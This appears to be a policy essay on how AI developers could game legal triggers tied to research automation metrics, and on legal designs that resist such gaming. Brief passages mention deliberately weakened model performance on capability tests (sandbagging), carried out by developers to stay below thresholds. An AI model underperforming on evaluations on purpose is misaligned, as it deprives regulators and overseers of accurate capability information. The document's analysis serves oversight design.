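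The main weakness of capital share is that many things other than automation can change it. Suppose a company spends $8 billion a year on computing for research, $1.5 billion on research staff and $0.5 billion on everything else. Its capital share is 80%. If AI replaced half the staff with no additional computing, the share would rise to 86.5%. If the company kept all its staff and computing became 50% more expensive, the share would rise to 85.7%. Chan and colleagues also mention that larger training runs and wasteful use of chips can raise the share without automation.

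Accounting choices, which they do not discuss, can lower the capital share without any change in research. Suppose the $8 billion is the yearly cost of chips that the company owns and writes off over four years. Writing them off over six years instead would cut the yearly cost to $5.3 billion and the capital share to 73%. Investors and auditors might notice the change in the company's accounts, but the company could argue that the chips last that long. A regulator could reduce this problem by setting one depreciation period for all developers.

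### AI permission lists

A permission list records which actions AI systems may take by themselves, such as changing production code or starting a training run, and which need human approval. Companies have to make these decisions anyway when they use agents, and the list could reveal a major change before research results do. A company that lets agents launch large training runs without human approval is probably relying on them heavily.

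The easiest way for a company to change the list would be to add an approval requirement and let staff approve everything. Chan and colleagues warn that approvals can be "perfunctory" and that a company may grant exceptions easily. Permissions can also change for reasons largely unrelated to the amount of automation. A company might loosen them because its models have become more reliable, or tighten them after a security breach.

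The permission settings a company's systems enforce are better evidence than a written policy. If the software prevents an agent from starting a training run without approval, the company must accept a delay each time. An auditor could check whether the settings match the written list. But permission lists do not measure how often agents use their permissions, so a company with ten agents could have the same list as one with ten thousand.

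### Compute-efficiency gains and the pace of progress

If a company needed 100 units of computing last year to reach a given benchmark score and needs only 50 this year, its compute efficiency has doubled. AI-assisted research should speed up such improvements. A developer would have little reason to give them up, because they save it money and make its models better.

A developer could still report a smaller improvement by choosing the scale of the comparison. Chan and colleagues cite a study comparing the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 training operations but 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. A developer that wanted the lower figure could measure at the smaller scale and justify the choice by correctly saying that small tests are cheaper. Better data, better algorithms and larger training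 runs can all raise the figure, whether or not AI has automated any of the research. The metric also doesn't capture improvements that raise the best achievable score without reducing the compute needed to reach the old one.

Overall measures of the pace of progress leave similar room for choice. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Mowshowitz notes that adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR acknowledged that much of the evidence it could not publish also had several plausible interpretations. More access therefore doesn't guarantee a clear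 answer to whether the pace of progress has doubled.

Working out how much of the speed-up AI caused is even harder. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share falls below half once one takes into account the extra computing power that researchers probably had for their experiments. The argument uses a model in which

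software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

In this model, if AI doubles the effective amount of labour, progress becomes 2^0.55, or 1.46, times as fast. If the company also doubles the computing power for experiments, progress becomes twice as fast as it was originally. The company may have bought the extra computing power because AI gave its researchers more experiments to run. A developer could attribute the extra speed to the chips and report a low contribution from AI, while a regulator could reasonably attribute the whole speed-up to AI. A trigger based on the total speed-up would avoid this dispute, but it would also fire when a company had only bought far more chips.

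### Records that companies already keep

The House monitoring bill would have developers report a metric that they keep in the ordinary course of business. If managers use the metric to assign staff and chips, falsifying it would lead them to make bad decisions. A developer could keep an accurate version for itself and a false one for the regulator, but employees who worked with both would notice.

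A company can also stop tracking a metric, or never start. Suppose managers use a weekly chart of the share of experiments designed by AI agents, and it saves the company $5 million a year by helping it allocate work. If the chart could trigger duties that cost $100 million, the company would do better to get rid of it. It could also replace the percentages with "low", "medium" and "high", which might be good enough for managers but useless for applying a numerical threshold.

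Companies also drop metrics for ordinary reasons, such as when a test becomes too easy or a manager leaves, so a discontinued metric is weak evidence that a company is avoiding a legal trigger. And many useful metrics don't exist yet. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies start tracking several neglected ones, but a law that applied only to companies that did so would penalise them for following that advice.

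A company is least likely to stop keeping records that it needs to operate. It could cancel a staff survey, but it has to know which computing jobs are using its chips, whom it employs and which systems its AI agents can access. A regulator could have an auditor calculate the metric from those records, even if managers don't. A trigger that used several indicators could also count a missing one as high unless the company provided an adequate substitute.

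### Requiring two of four indicators

Chan and colleagues think their metrics are most useful together, because one can make up for another's weaknesses. For example, they would be more concerned if AI took a larger part in important decisions while the number of defects in its work rose. A legal trigger could likewise fire when any two of four indicators are high.

In an invented example, all four indicators are high, and a developer could lower each of them below its threshold at a different cost.

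| Indicator | Cost of lowering it |
|---|---|
| Staff survey | $10 million |
| Permission list | $20 million |
| Researchers' time | $80 million |
| Computing use | $200 million |

To escape the trigger, the developer must leave no more than one indicator high. It would choose the three cheapest to lower, at a cost of 10 + 20 + 80 = $110 million. If the duties cost $100 million, as in the earlier examples, complying would be cheaper. Escaping a trigger that used only the staff survey would cost $10 million.

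If m indicators are high and the rule requires k of them, the developer has to lower m − k + 1 indicators to avoid triggering it. A lower k therefore makes the rule harder to avoid.

| Rule | Indicators the developer must lower | Cost of escape |
|---|---|---|
| Any one is high | 4 | $310 million |
| Any two are high | 3 | $110 million |
| Any three are high | 2 | $30 million |
| All four are high | 1 | $10 million |

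A rule that requires all four indicators to be high is as easy to escape as one based on the survey alone. A rule based only on computing use would cost $200 million to escape, more than the two-of-four rule. Combining indicators is therefore mainly useful when regulators don't know which one is hardest to game or worry that the best one may stop working.

The calculation also assumes that the developer needs a separate action to lower each indicator. Suppose the rule ignores contractors, and the developer moves its agents' work to one for an extra $15 million. This could lower its computing use, change how its own researchers spend their time and take the riskiest permissions off its list. Only the survey result would still be high, so the developer would escape the rule for $15 million instead of $110 million. Counting the contractor's work would block this method, but regulators should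 also look for indicators that no single action can lower at once, and estimate the cheapest combination of actions instead of adding up separate costs.

Adding indicators can also cause false alarms. Suppose each of the four has an independent 10% chance of being high in a given quarter for innocent reasons. A rule that fires when any one is high would produce a false alarm in 34% of quarters, compared with 10% for a single indicator. The two-of-four rule would do so in only 5%.

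That advantage disappears if the indicators tend to rise together. A rise in chip prices won't affect a staff survey, but one large order of chips could raise both computing use and the capital share of spending. If two of the four indicators always rise together, and do so for innocent reasons in 10% of quarters, the false-alarm rate increases from 5% to about 11%. Even if the indicators are independent, when each is high for innocent reasons in 30% of quarters, the two-of-four rule gives a false alarm in 35% of quarters, compared with 30% for a single indicator.

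With a 5% false alarm rate per quarter, a company would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm over three years if the quarters were independent. An outside check before the expensive duties began would make these mistakes less costly and give the company a chance to show that the change in its figures had an innocent cause.

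## Which legal rules are hard to game

Even if a regulator chooses the best available metric and sets a threshold, such as 50% automation, the rest of the law still affects how much a developer gains from a lower figure, who has to prove the figure is right, and the penalty if it is wrong.

### Duties that grow with the figure

In the earlier examples, duties costing $100 million a year began all at once, so a developer that reported 49% instead of 52% saved the full $100 million. A law could instead add duties costing $2 million a year for every percentage point of automation. A developer at 50% would still pay $100 million a year, but reporting 49% instead of 52% would save it only $6 million.

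| Change in the reported figure | Saving if all duties begin at 50% | Saving at $2 million per point |
|---|---|---|
| 52% to 49% | $100 million | $6 million |
| 60% to 49% | $100 million | $22 million |
| 80% to 30% | $100 million | $100 million |
| 40% to 30% | Nothing | $20 million |

Graded duties work well when each point is expensive to remove, because the developer stops once removing the next point would cost more than the $2 million it saves. They do little against a cheap method that lowers the figure a lot. The two-minute signatures in an earlier example lowered the unreviewed share from 80% to 30%, which would save $100 million under either a graded rule or a single threshold. Grading also gives a developer at 40%, which a single threshold would not affect, a reason to lower its figure.

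Some duties are easy to adjust by degree. An auditor can check 2% of the AI's work at one company and 20% at another, and reports can be yearly or monthly. Protection against theft is harder to adjust because a thief needs only one weak point. A pause is harder still, since a developer either starts a training run or doesn't. A law could vary the length of a waiting period, for example by adding a day for each percentage point above 30%, but that would not help if the purpose of the wait was to stop a particular training run.

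Lawmakers can also split one large jump in obligations into smaller steps. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, has two tiers based on size. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months must publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year. If the developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, a licensed body also assesses whether its safeguards are adequate. Obligations still rise suddenly at each step, and large banks have trimmed their year-end figures to avoid similar increases.

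*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes disclosure rules with no automation threshold. Every covered developer would report on its automated research each quarter and report any material change within four business days. The government would never penalise a developer for a truthful disclosure alone. But each developer's safety framework would also have to set capability thresholds for automated research and say what happens when a model crosses them. A truthful filing could show that a model had crossed a threshold and so trigger expensive duties, which would again give developers an incentive to report low figures.

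Another option is to make the duties cheaper to comply with. *Automated Compliance* (2026), a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, suggests that some rules should take effect only once AI tools can automate compliance with them. Developers would then save less by avoiding the duties, but there would be another trigger to argue over, and a pause would still be expensive.

### Judging an arrangement by its purpose

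Tax authorities often face arrangements that comply with tax rules but defeat their purpose. Since 2013, the UK has had a general anti-abuse rule, which lets the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), cancel the advantage gained from an abusive arrangement. HMRC's *Information about the general anti-abuse rule* describes two tests. The first is whether gaining a tax advantage was one of the arrangement's main purposes. The second, the "double reasonableness" test, is whether anyone could reasonably regard the arrangement as a reasonable course of action. Contrived steps and attempts to exploit gaps in the law count against the taxpayer. HMRC must also ask a panel of independent tax specialists for its opinion.

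A similar clause could block the crudest ways around a research automation trigger. The regulator could ignore approvals that a developer added just to lower its measured level of automation. If the developer paid a contractor extra to run the same agents on the same experiments, with no other benefit, the regulator could count that work as the developer's own.

The clause would probably miss most of the subtler measurement choices. HMRC's *General anti-abuse rule (GAAR) guidance* (2020) explains that HMRC must prove abuse and that the taxpayer gets the benefit of any reasonable doubt. A developer that measured progress against a 9-fold baseline instead of a 6-fold one could easily find respected researchers who preferred 9. HMRC can also compare a tax loss with the real economic loss, where a large gap suggests abuse, but a regulator of AI research would often have no independent figure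 for the true level of automation.

The main drawback is legal uncertainty. When the UK rule was still a draft, the law firm Macfarlanes argued in *The GAAR* (2012) that a test based on reasonableness, instead of artificiality, would make normal tax planning uncertain. Canada's courts treat their version as a last resort, according to *The General Anti-Avoidance Rule* (Trotta, 2025), and the country recently added a 25% penalty to it. Uncertainty would be worse in AI research at first. HMRC considers whether an arrangement fits established practice it has accepted before, but AI developers have almost no such practice to point to. An expert panel could gradually fill the gap by publishing its opinions on real cases.

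Courts and regulators can also read an ordinary definition in light of its purpose, without a separate clause. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* recommends this for the Act's duty to report serious incidents, which depends heavily on one definition. OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, and LawAI thinks uncertainty about the duty's scope may partly explain why. A broader reading makes a narrow definition less useful to a developer, but nobody knows how broad the reading is until a court rules.

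### Designation and presumptions

A law could also let officials designate a developer as covered regardless of its metrics. There is a precedent in the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which the US Congress created after the 2008 financial crisis. The council can place a financial company that isn't a bank under Federal Reserve supervision if the company's failure could threaten the financial system. It designated the insurers AIG, Prudential and MetLife, as well as GE Capital, General Electric's lending business. Because the council weighed many factors, a company could not escape designation by lowering one number. GE Capital was released in 2016 after selling most of its business, which actually reduced the risk.

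MetLife sued, and a federal judge struck down its designation in 2016, partly because the council had not considered the costs to the company. By the end of 2018, the council had released the other two insurers, and no company remained designated. Discretionary rules are hard to game by manipulating metrics, but a developer can still challenge a decision in court or lobby the officials responsible, who can also make mistakes or play favourites.

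The risk of arbitrary decisions is already visible in AI policy. ARI wrote in August that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". When the criteria are unspecified, a developer can't deliberately stay just below a threshold, but it also can't plan how to comply.

ARI would give the government a narrower emergency power. Senior officials named in the law could order a developer to halt dangerous work at once, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. These limits make abuse less likely, but they also make the power unsuitable for deciding whether a developer is at 45% or 55% automation, since neither figure would show that severe harm was imminent.

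A presumption leaves less to officials because it puts the burden of proof on the developer. Tech Jacks Solutions explains that when a model passes the EU AI Act's compute threshold, the developer has to show that the model doesn't pose systemic risk. A research automation law could similarly presume that every developer spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research had passed the law's automation threshold, unless the developer proved otherwise.

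A presumption that a developer has crossed the threshold would matter most when the evidence is unclear. If the threshold were a twofold speed-up and the evidence were METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for Anthropic, a regulator that had to prove a crossing would probably fail, and so would a developer that had to disprove one. A presumption also removes the incentive to avoid collecting evidence, because a developer that stopped tracking its automation or tested its models late would have nothing to rebut it with.

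The developer would still choose which evidence to offer, so it could use the same favourable tests and definitions as before. The rebuttal would be harder to game if an auditor calculated the figures from the company's computing and payroll records. The fact that triggers the presumption also needs checking. Ansari found that compute rules in the EU and the United States relied on self-reported figures, with no independent technical way to verify them. A presumption mainly burdens large developers that have automated little. They would have to pay for proof, and the rule might cover them by mistake if their records were poor.

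### Penalties and whistleblowers

New York's RAISE Act caps its fines at fixed amounts, however much a developer saves by breaking the law. A penalty can instead grow with the gain, as it does under the UK's anti-abuse rule, which sets it at 60% of the tax advantage that HMRC cancels.

In the earlier example, a developer could spend $2 million on falsifying its figure to escape duties costing $100 million, with a one in four chance that the regulator would catch it. If a caught developer had to perform the duties and pay another 60% of their cost, lying would cost an average of

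2 + 0.25 × (100 + 60) = $42 million

That is still much cheaper than complying. If we ignore the small cost of the lie itself, the penalty deters lying only if it is at least (1 − p) / p times the gain, where p is the chance of being caught. At a 25% chance, the penalty has to be at least three times the gain. A penalty of 60% of the gain is enough only if the chance is at least 62.5%.

The same penalty can work better against avoidance, because developers often do it openly. Suppose a developer spends $20 million on an arrangement that the regulator has a 50% chance of overturning under an anti-abuse clause, which would cost the developer another $160 million. The average cost is 20 + 0.5 × 160, or $100 million, the same as performing the duties.

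California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, took a different approach. According to Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*, one version set the fine for a first violation after harm had occurred at 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. The fine therefore grows with the size of the model, which may have little to do with how much the developer gains by breaking the law. A developer that spent $200 million on training and avoided duties that would have cost $100 million to meet would risk a first fine of $20 million, and only if the model had already caused harm.

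The gain on which the penalty is based is hard to estimate, because it includes customers whom the developer would have lost to rivals during a delay that never happened. A triple penalty would also be ruinous for an honest mistake, and METR's three time horizons for one model show how much the results of honest methods can differ. ARI would protect developers that correct their own errors in good faith. The bill that rewrote New York's RAISE Act likewise exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. These exemptions are sensible, but a dishonest developer could also claim them, and a regulator could defeat that defence only with evidence of what the developer's staff knew.

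Employees can supply that evidence, and the chance that they will raises p. California's SB 53 lets the employees it protects sue and seek court orders if the company retaliates, according to the National Law Review. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that such protection was common across the frameworks it compared, but New York's RAISE Act lacked it. New York instead requires developers to register, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

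Protection from dismissal may not be enough for someone who expects never to work in the industry again. Under US securities law, the Securities and Exchange Commission also pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. If a research automation law copied this, an informant would receive at least $30 million from a $300 million penalty collected in full.

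An anti-abuse clause would also make the developer's purpose relevant, so whistleblowers could help counter avoidance by providing evidence of intent, such as an email asking staff to "get us under 50 before the audit."

The records that show how much research AI does also describe the research, so a whistleblower who disclosed them carelessly could help competitors or foreign spies. A developer might also respond to whistleblowing by letting fewer employees see the records, which would leave fewer people able to notice a false figure.

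### Tests that developers can't prepare for

In September 2015, a week after accusing Volkswagen of cheating, the US Environmental Protection Agency told carmakers that it might also test their vehicles under driving conditions outside the standard laboratory procedure. The emission limits stayed the same, but manufacturers could no longer be sure how their vehicles would be tested.

A regulator can make a research automation threshold harder to game by having evaluators inside the company slip test tasks into the agents' normal work. The company would then have to make its agents worse at real research to lower the result. Drawing a different set of tasks each time from a private pool is less effective here. It keeps a company that wants a high score from training its model on the answers, but a company trying to stay below the threshold wants a low score, which it can get on a test it has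 never seen by giving the model weak tools or too little time.

Secret tests can also hide the regulator's mistakes. If a task has a faulty answer key, the developer can't object until it sees the task. The regulator could release each set of tasks after using it and let the developer challenge the result, but it would then need a steady supply of new ones, and tasks that take a skilled person weeks to complete are expensive to write. Choosing at random which projects or days to inspect avoids much of this problem, because the standard stays public.

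### A simulation of firms learning a rule

Xufeng He (2026), in *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules*, simulated how firms respond when a regulation becomes precise enough for software to apply. Each of 80 simulated firms repeatedly chose among seven strategies, which ranged from doing more than the law required to openly breaking it, and included moving into a loophole. The firms learned which strategies paid best and sometimes copied successful competitors. Each run lasted 240 periods, with 30 runs for each kind of rule.

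The paper tests four hypotheses:

- Precise rules make the regulator's measurements cluster near the legal limit, and draw firms' real conduct there too if the search for the limit is strong enough.
- Copying between firms may spread profitable ways of staying near the limit.
- If a regulator keeps adjusting the threshold, firms may simply follow it.
- An anti-gaming design mainly reduces harm, and has a weaker effect on the use of loopholes.

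The anti-gaming design adjusts the rule over time and varies audits at random without increasing their expected number. Its "outcome guardrail" can prompt an intervention when an imperfect measure of harm is high, even if the firm is within the limit. The simulation also included a regulator that learned by trial and error.

| Rule | Firms whose conduct is just inside the limit | Consumer harm (index) | Choices of the loophole strategy |
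|---|---|---|---|
| Vague, fixed | 36.7% | 0.175 | 14.5% |
| Precise, fixed | 41.1% | 0.202 | 11.4% |
| Precise, regularly adjusted | 40.9% | 0.194 | 12.2% |
| Precise, set by a learning regulator | 38.2% | 0.183 | 13.3% |
| Precise, with anti-gaming design | 38.0% | 0.177 | 12.6% |

Compared with the precise fixed rule, the anti-gaming design cut harm by about 12%, but use of the loophole strategy rose slightly. The wider group of strategies near or beyond the limit fell from 86.8% to 80.2% of firms' choices. Regular adjustment alone reduced harm a little and had no reliable effect on how many firms stayed just inside the limit. The learning regulator did better on both measures but changed its rules far more often than any other.

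Nearly all of the reduction in harm came from the outcome guardrail. In a smaller set of runs, harm was 0.177 with the full design, 0.179 without the random variation in audits, and 0.197 without the guardrail. With neither feature but a higher chance of an audit (16% instead of 12%), harm was 0.196. The effect on clustering was less robust and disappeared under a wider definition of "just inside the limit".

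These results show what can happen under the paper's assumptions and do not estimate how real firms behave. The paper assigned each strategy its cost and harm, and its simulated market has more than ten times as many firms as frontier AI. The vague fixed rule did about as well on harm as the anti-gaming design, so the simulation does not by itself support making rules more precise.

The guardrail could still be a useful model for a research automation law. A regulator could review any developer whose models were improving twice as fast as before, even if it reported only 30% automation. The paper recommends that a guardrail lead to a review or closer auditing instead of automatic liability, and that firms get reasons and a chance to respond. It also recommends randomizing only who gets inspected, so that the law itself stays public.

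### Replacing a worn-out metric

Even a good metric will eventually need replacing, as models master its tasks or developers learn how to lower it. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026) argue in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* that regulators should expect this and study each failure instead of just writing a harder test. They recommend regular independent reviews of whether a metric still measures what it is supposed to. Warning signs include scores that suddenly reach the maximum, leading systems that all score about the same, and test results that no longer match what happens in practice. They also recommend using several metrics and several evaluators with different incentives, because a single combined score can hide a fall in one area behind a rise in another.

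Every major evaluation framework would have a sunset clause, under which it expires unless somebody shows that it still works. When a metric triggers expensive duties, an expiry date could give developers a reason to delay agreement on a replacement. If the duties cost $100 million a year and lapse with the metric, each six-month delay saves the developer $50 million. The law could prevent this by keeping the old metric in force until the new one takes effect, or by presuming that developers are covered in the meantime.

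Each replacement also reopens the argument over where to put the threshold. Gasser and colleagues cite US guidance on AI medical devices, which provides for a plan, written in advance, of how a system will change and how the company will validate the changes. A research automation law could similarly limit arguments over the threshold by fixing the method for replacing a test before anyone knows whom the result will favour. For example, the regulator could run the same public models on both tests. If models that score 50 on the old test score 35 on the new one, a threshold of 50 would become 35. Using public models would stop a developer from underperforming on purpose during the comparison.

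The power to update a rule does little good if officials don't use it. According to the Center for Data Innovation, the European Commission can amend the AI Act's compute threshold by itself, while California's SB 53 requires only a yearly reassessment. Yet Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold, which dates from 2023, although experts and EU governments had urged it to.

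Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them, even if better algorithms made dangerous models cheaper to train. They would review the thresholds at least every two years, and a change would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. Advance notice is fair to companies, but 180 days is a long time in this field. At the 3.6-month doubling time that METR reported in November, time horizons would grow about threefold in 180 days and a hundredfold in two years.

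### Doubts about writing standards at all

In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, an essay from early 2026, Dean Ball doubts that "bureaucrats sitting around a table" could currently write standards for frontier AI that improve on what companies already do. Ball, who wrote the draft federal law with a spending test, takes automated AI research seriously and considers an intelligence explosion possible, but he thinks an attempt to write such standards would probably make safety worse. Advanced AI will also change which standards are possible and desirable, so rules written today could soon be wrong.

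Ball is writing about safety and security standards, not automation triggers in particular. A trigger is less ambitious in that it only has to establish when duties begin, but it still needs a metric, a baseline and a threshold. Anthropic has found its own threshold hard to apply even with full access to its research. Companies' proposals for legislation don't supply the missing details. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's framework set out the pre-emption of state laws much more fully than its measurement methods or threshold definitions. Ball's objection is therefore strong against a numerical trigger for expensive duties, but weaker against a duty to disclose automation data, which could help officials write better rules.

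Ball would rather have independent private organisations check whether companies do what they say, much as auditors check financial statements, with federal agencies overseeing the checkers. This would make false claims riskier. It would do little about narrow definitions, because a verifier that holds a company to its own policy has to accept the policy's wording, which the company can rewrite. He acknowledges that the industry might capture the verifiers or that their work might become box-checking.

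ARI's blueprint tries to limit capture by capping the share of a verifier's revenue that can come from one developer. If enough qualified verifiers emerge, the developer would choose one and the government would assign another. A marked difference between their findings would prompt a review. The government would still judge whether a safety framework is adequate.

An earlier proposal would make developers want to be covered. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ball suggests that developers could opt into certification by a private body in exchange for protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI. Developers would have no reason to understate their automation to avoid coverage, but they would have a reason to look safer than they are and to pick the most lenient certifier. The protection would also take away some injured people's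 right to sue, and ARI rejects any such immunity.

### Regulating the company whatever its automation level

Lawmakers could drop the automation trigger and cover every large AI developer. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives sample wording that covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. It argues that companies change more slowly than models, and that generalist officials can follow a company's spending more easily than its technology.

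They also warn that a rule triggered by dangerous capabilities would discourage developers from looking for them. Under entity-based regulation, a developer is covered before it runs any test, so a worrying result doesn't bring it under the law. The law could require it to report regularly on new capabilities in any of its systems, and nobody would need to decide which small upgrade counted as a new model.

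If coverage depends only on spending, a developer gains nothing from choosing easier tasks, moving the baseline, adding human signatures or delaying a test. It could still split its spending among several companies, but courts and regulators already have ways to treat linked companies as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect such attempts to be obvious in an industry with so few firms. Developers could also argue over which costs count as AI research. The FRONTIER Act, which combines a spending test with tests for revenue and training compute, limits one such argument by counting development costs regardless of how a company's accounts treat them. But its duties for large developers apply only to companies with more than $50 million in revenue over 36 months, so a well-funded laboratory with no products would escape them.

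A company's size is an imperfect guide to risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that thresholds based on a company's properties may catch huge firms in other industries that are only exploring AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test reduces this problem by counting only spending on advanced AI, but they accept that it could miss dangerous models built by smaller developers if the necessary capabilities become widespread.

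Automation could even take a company out of coverage. Suppose a developer spends $800 million a year on computing and $400 million on research staff. If AI replaces half the staff with no extra computing, the developer's spending falls to exactly $1 billion, so it no longer meets the threshold of "more than $1 billion". Most developers would probably spend the savings on more chips, but a company close to the threshold would have a reason not to.

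A larger problem remains if lawmakers want some duties to depend on automation. They could require every large developer to publish a safety framework and report on its research, at a cost the biggest companies would hardly notice. They would be much less likely to make every large developer pause its research regardless of what its AI systems could do. If the law required a pause only for companies whose research was mostly automated, it would again need a metric and a threshold, and developers closest to the threshold would gain the most from lowering their measured automation.
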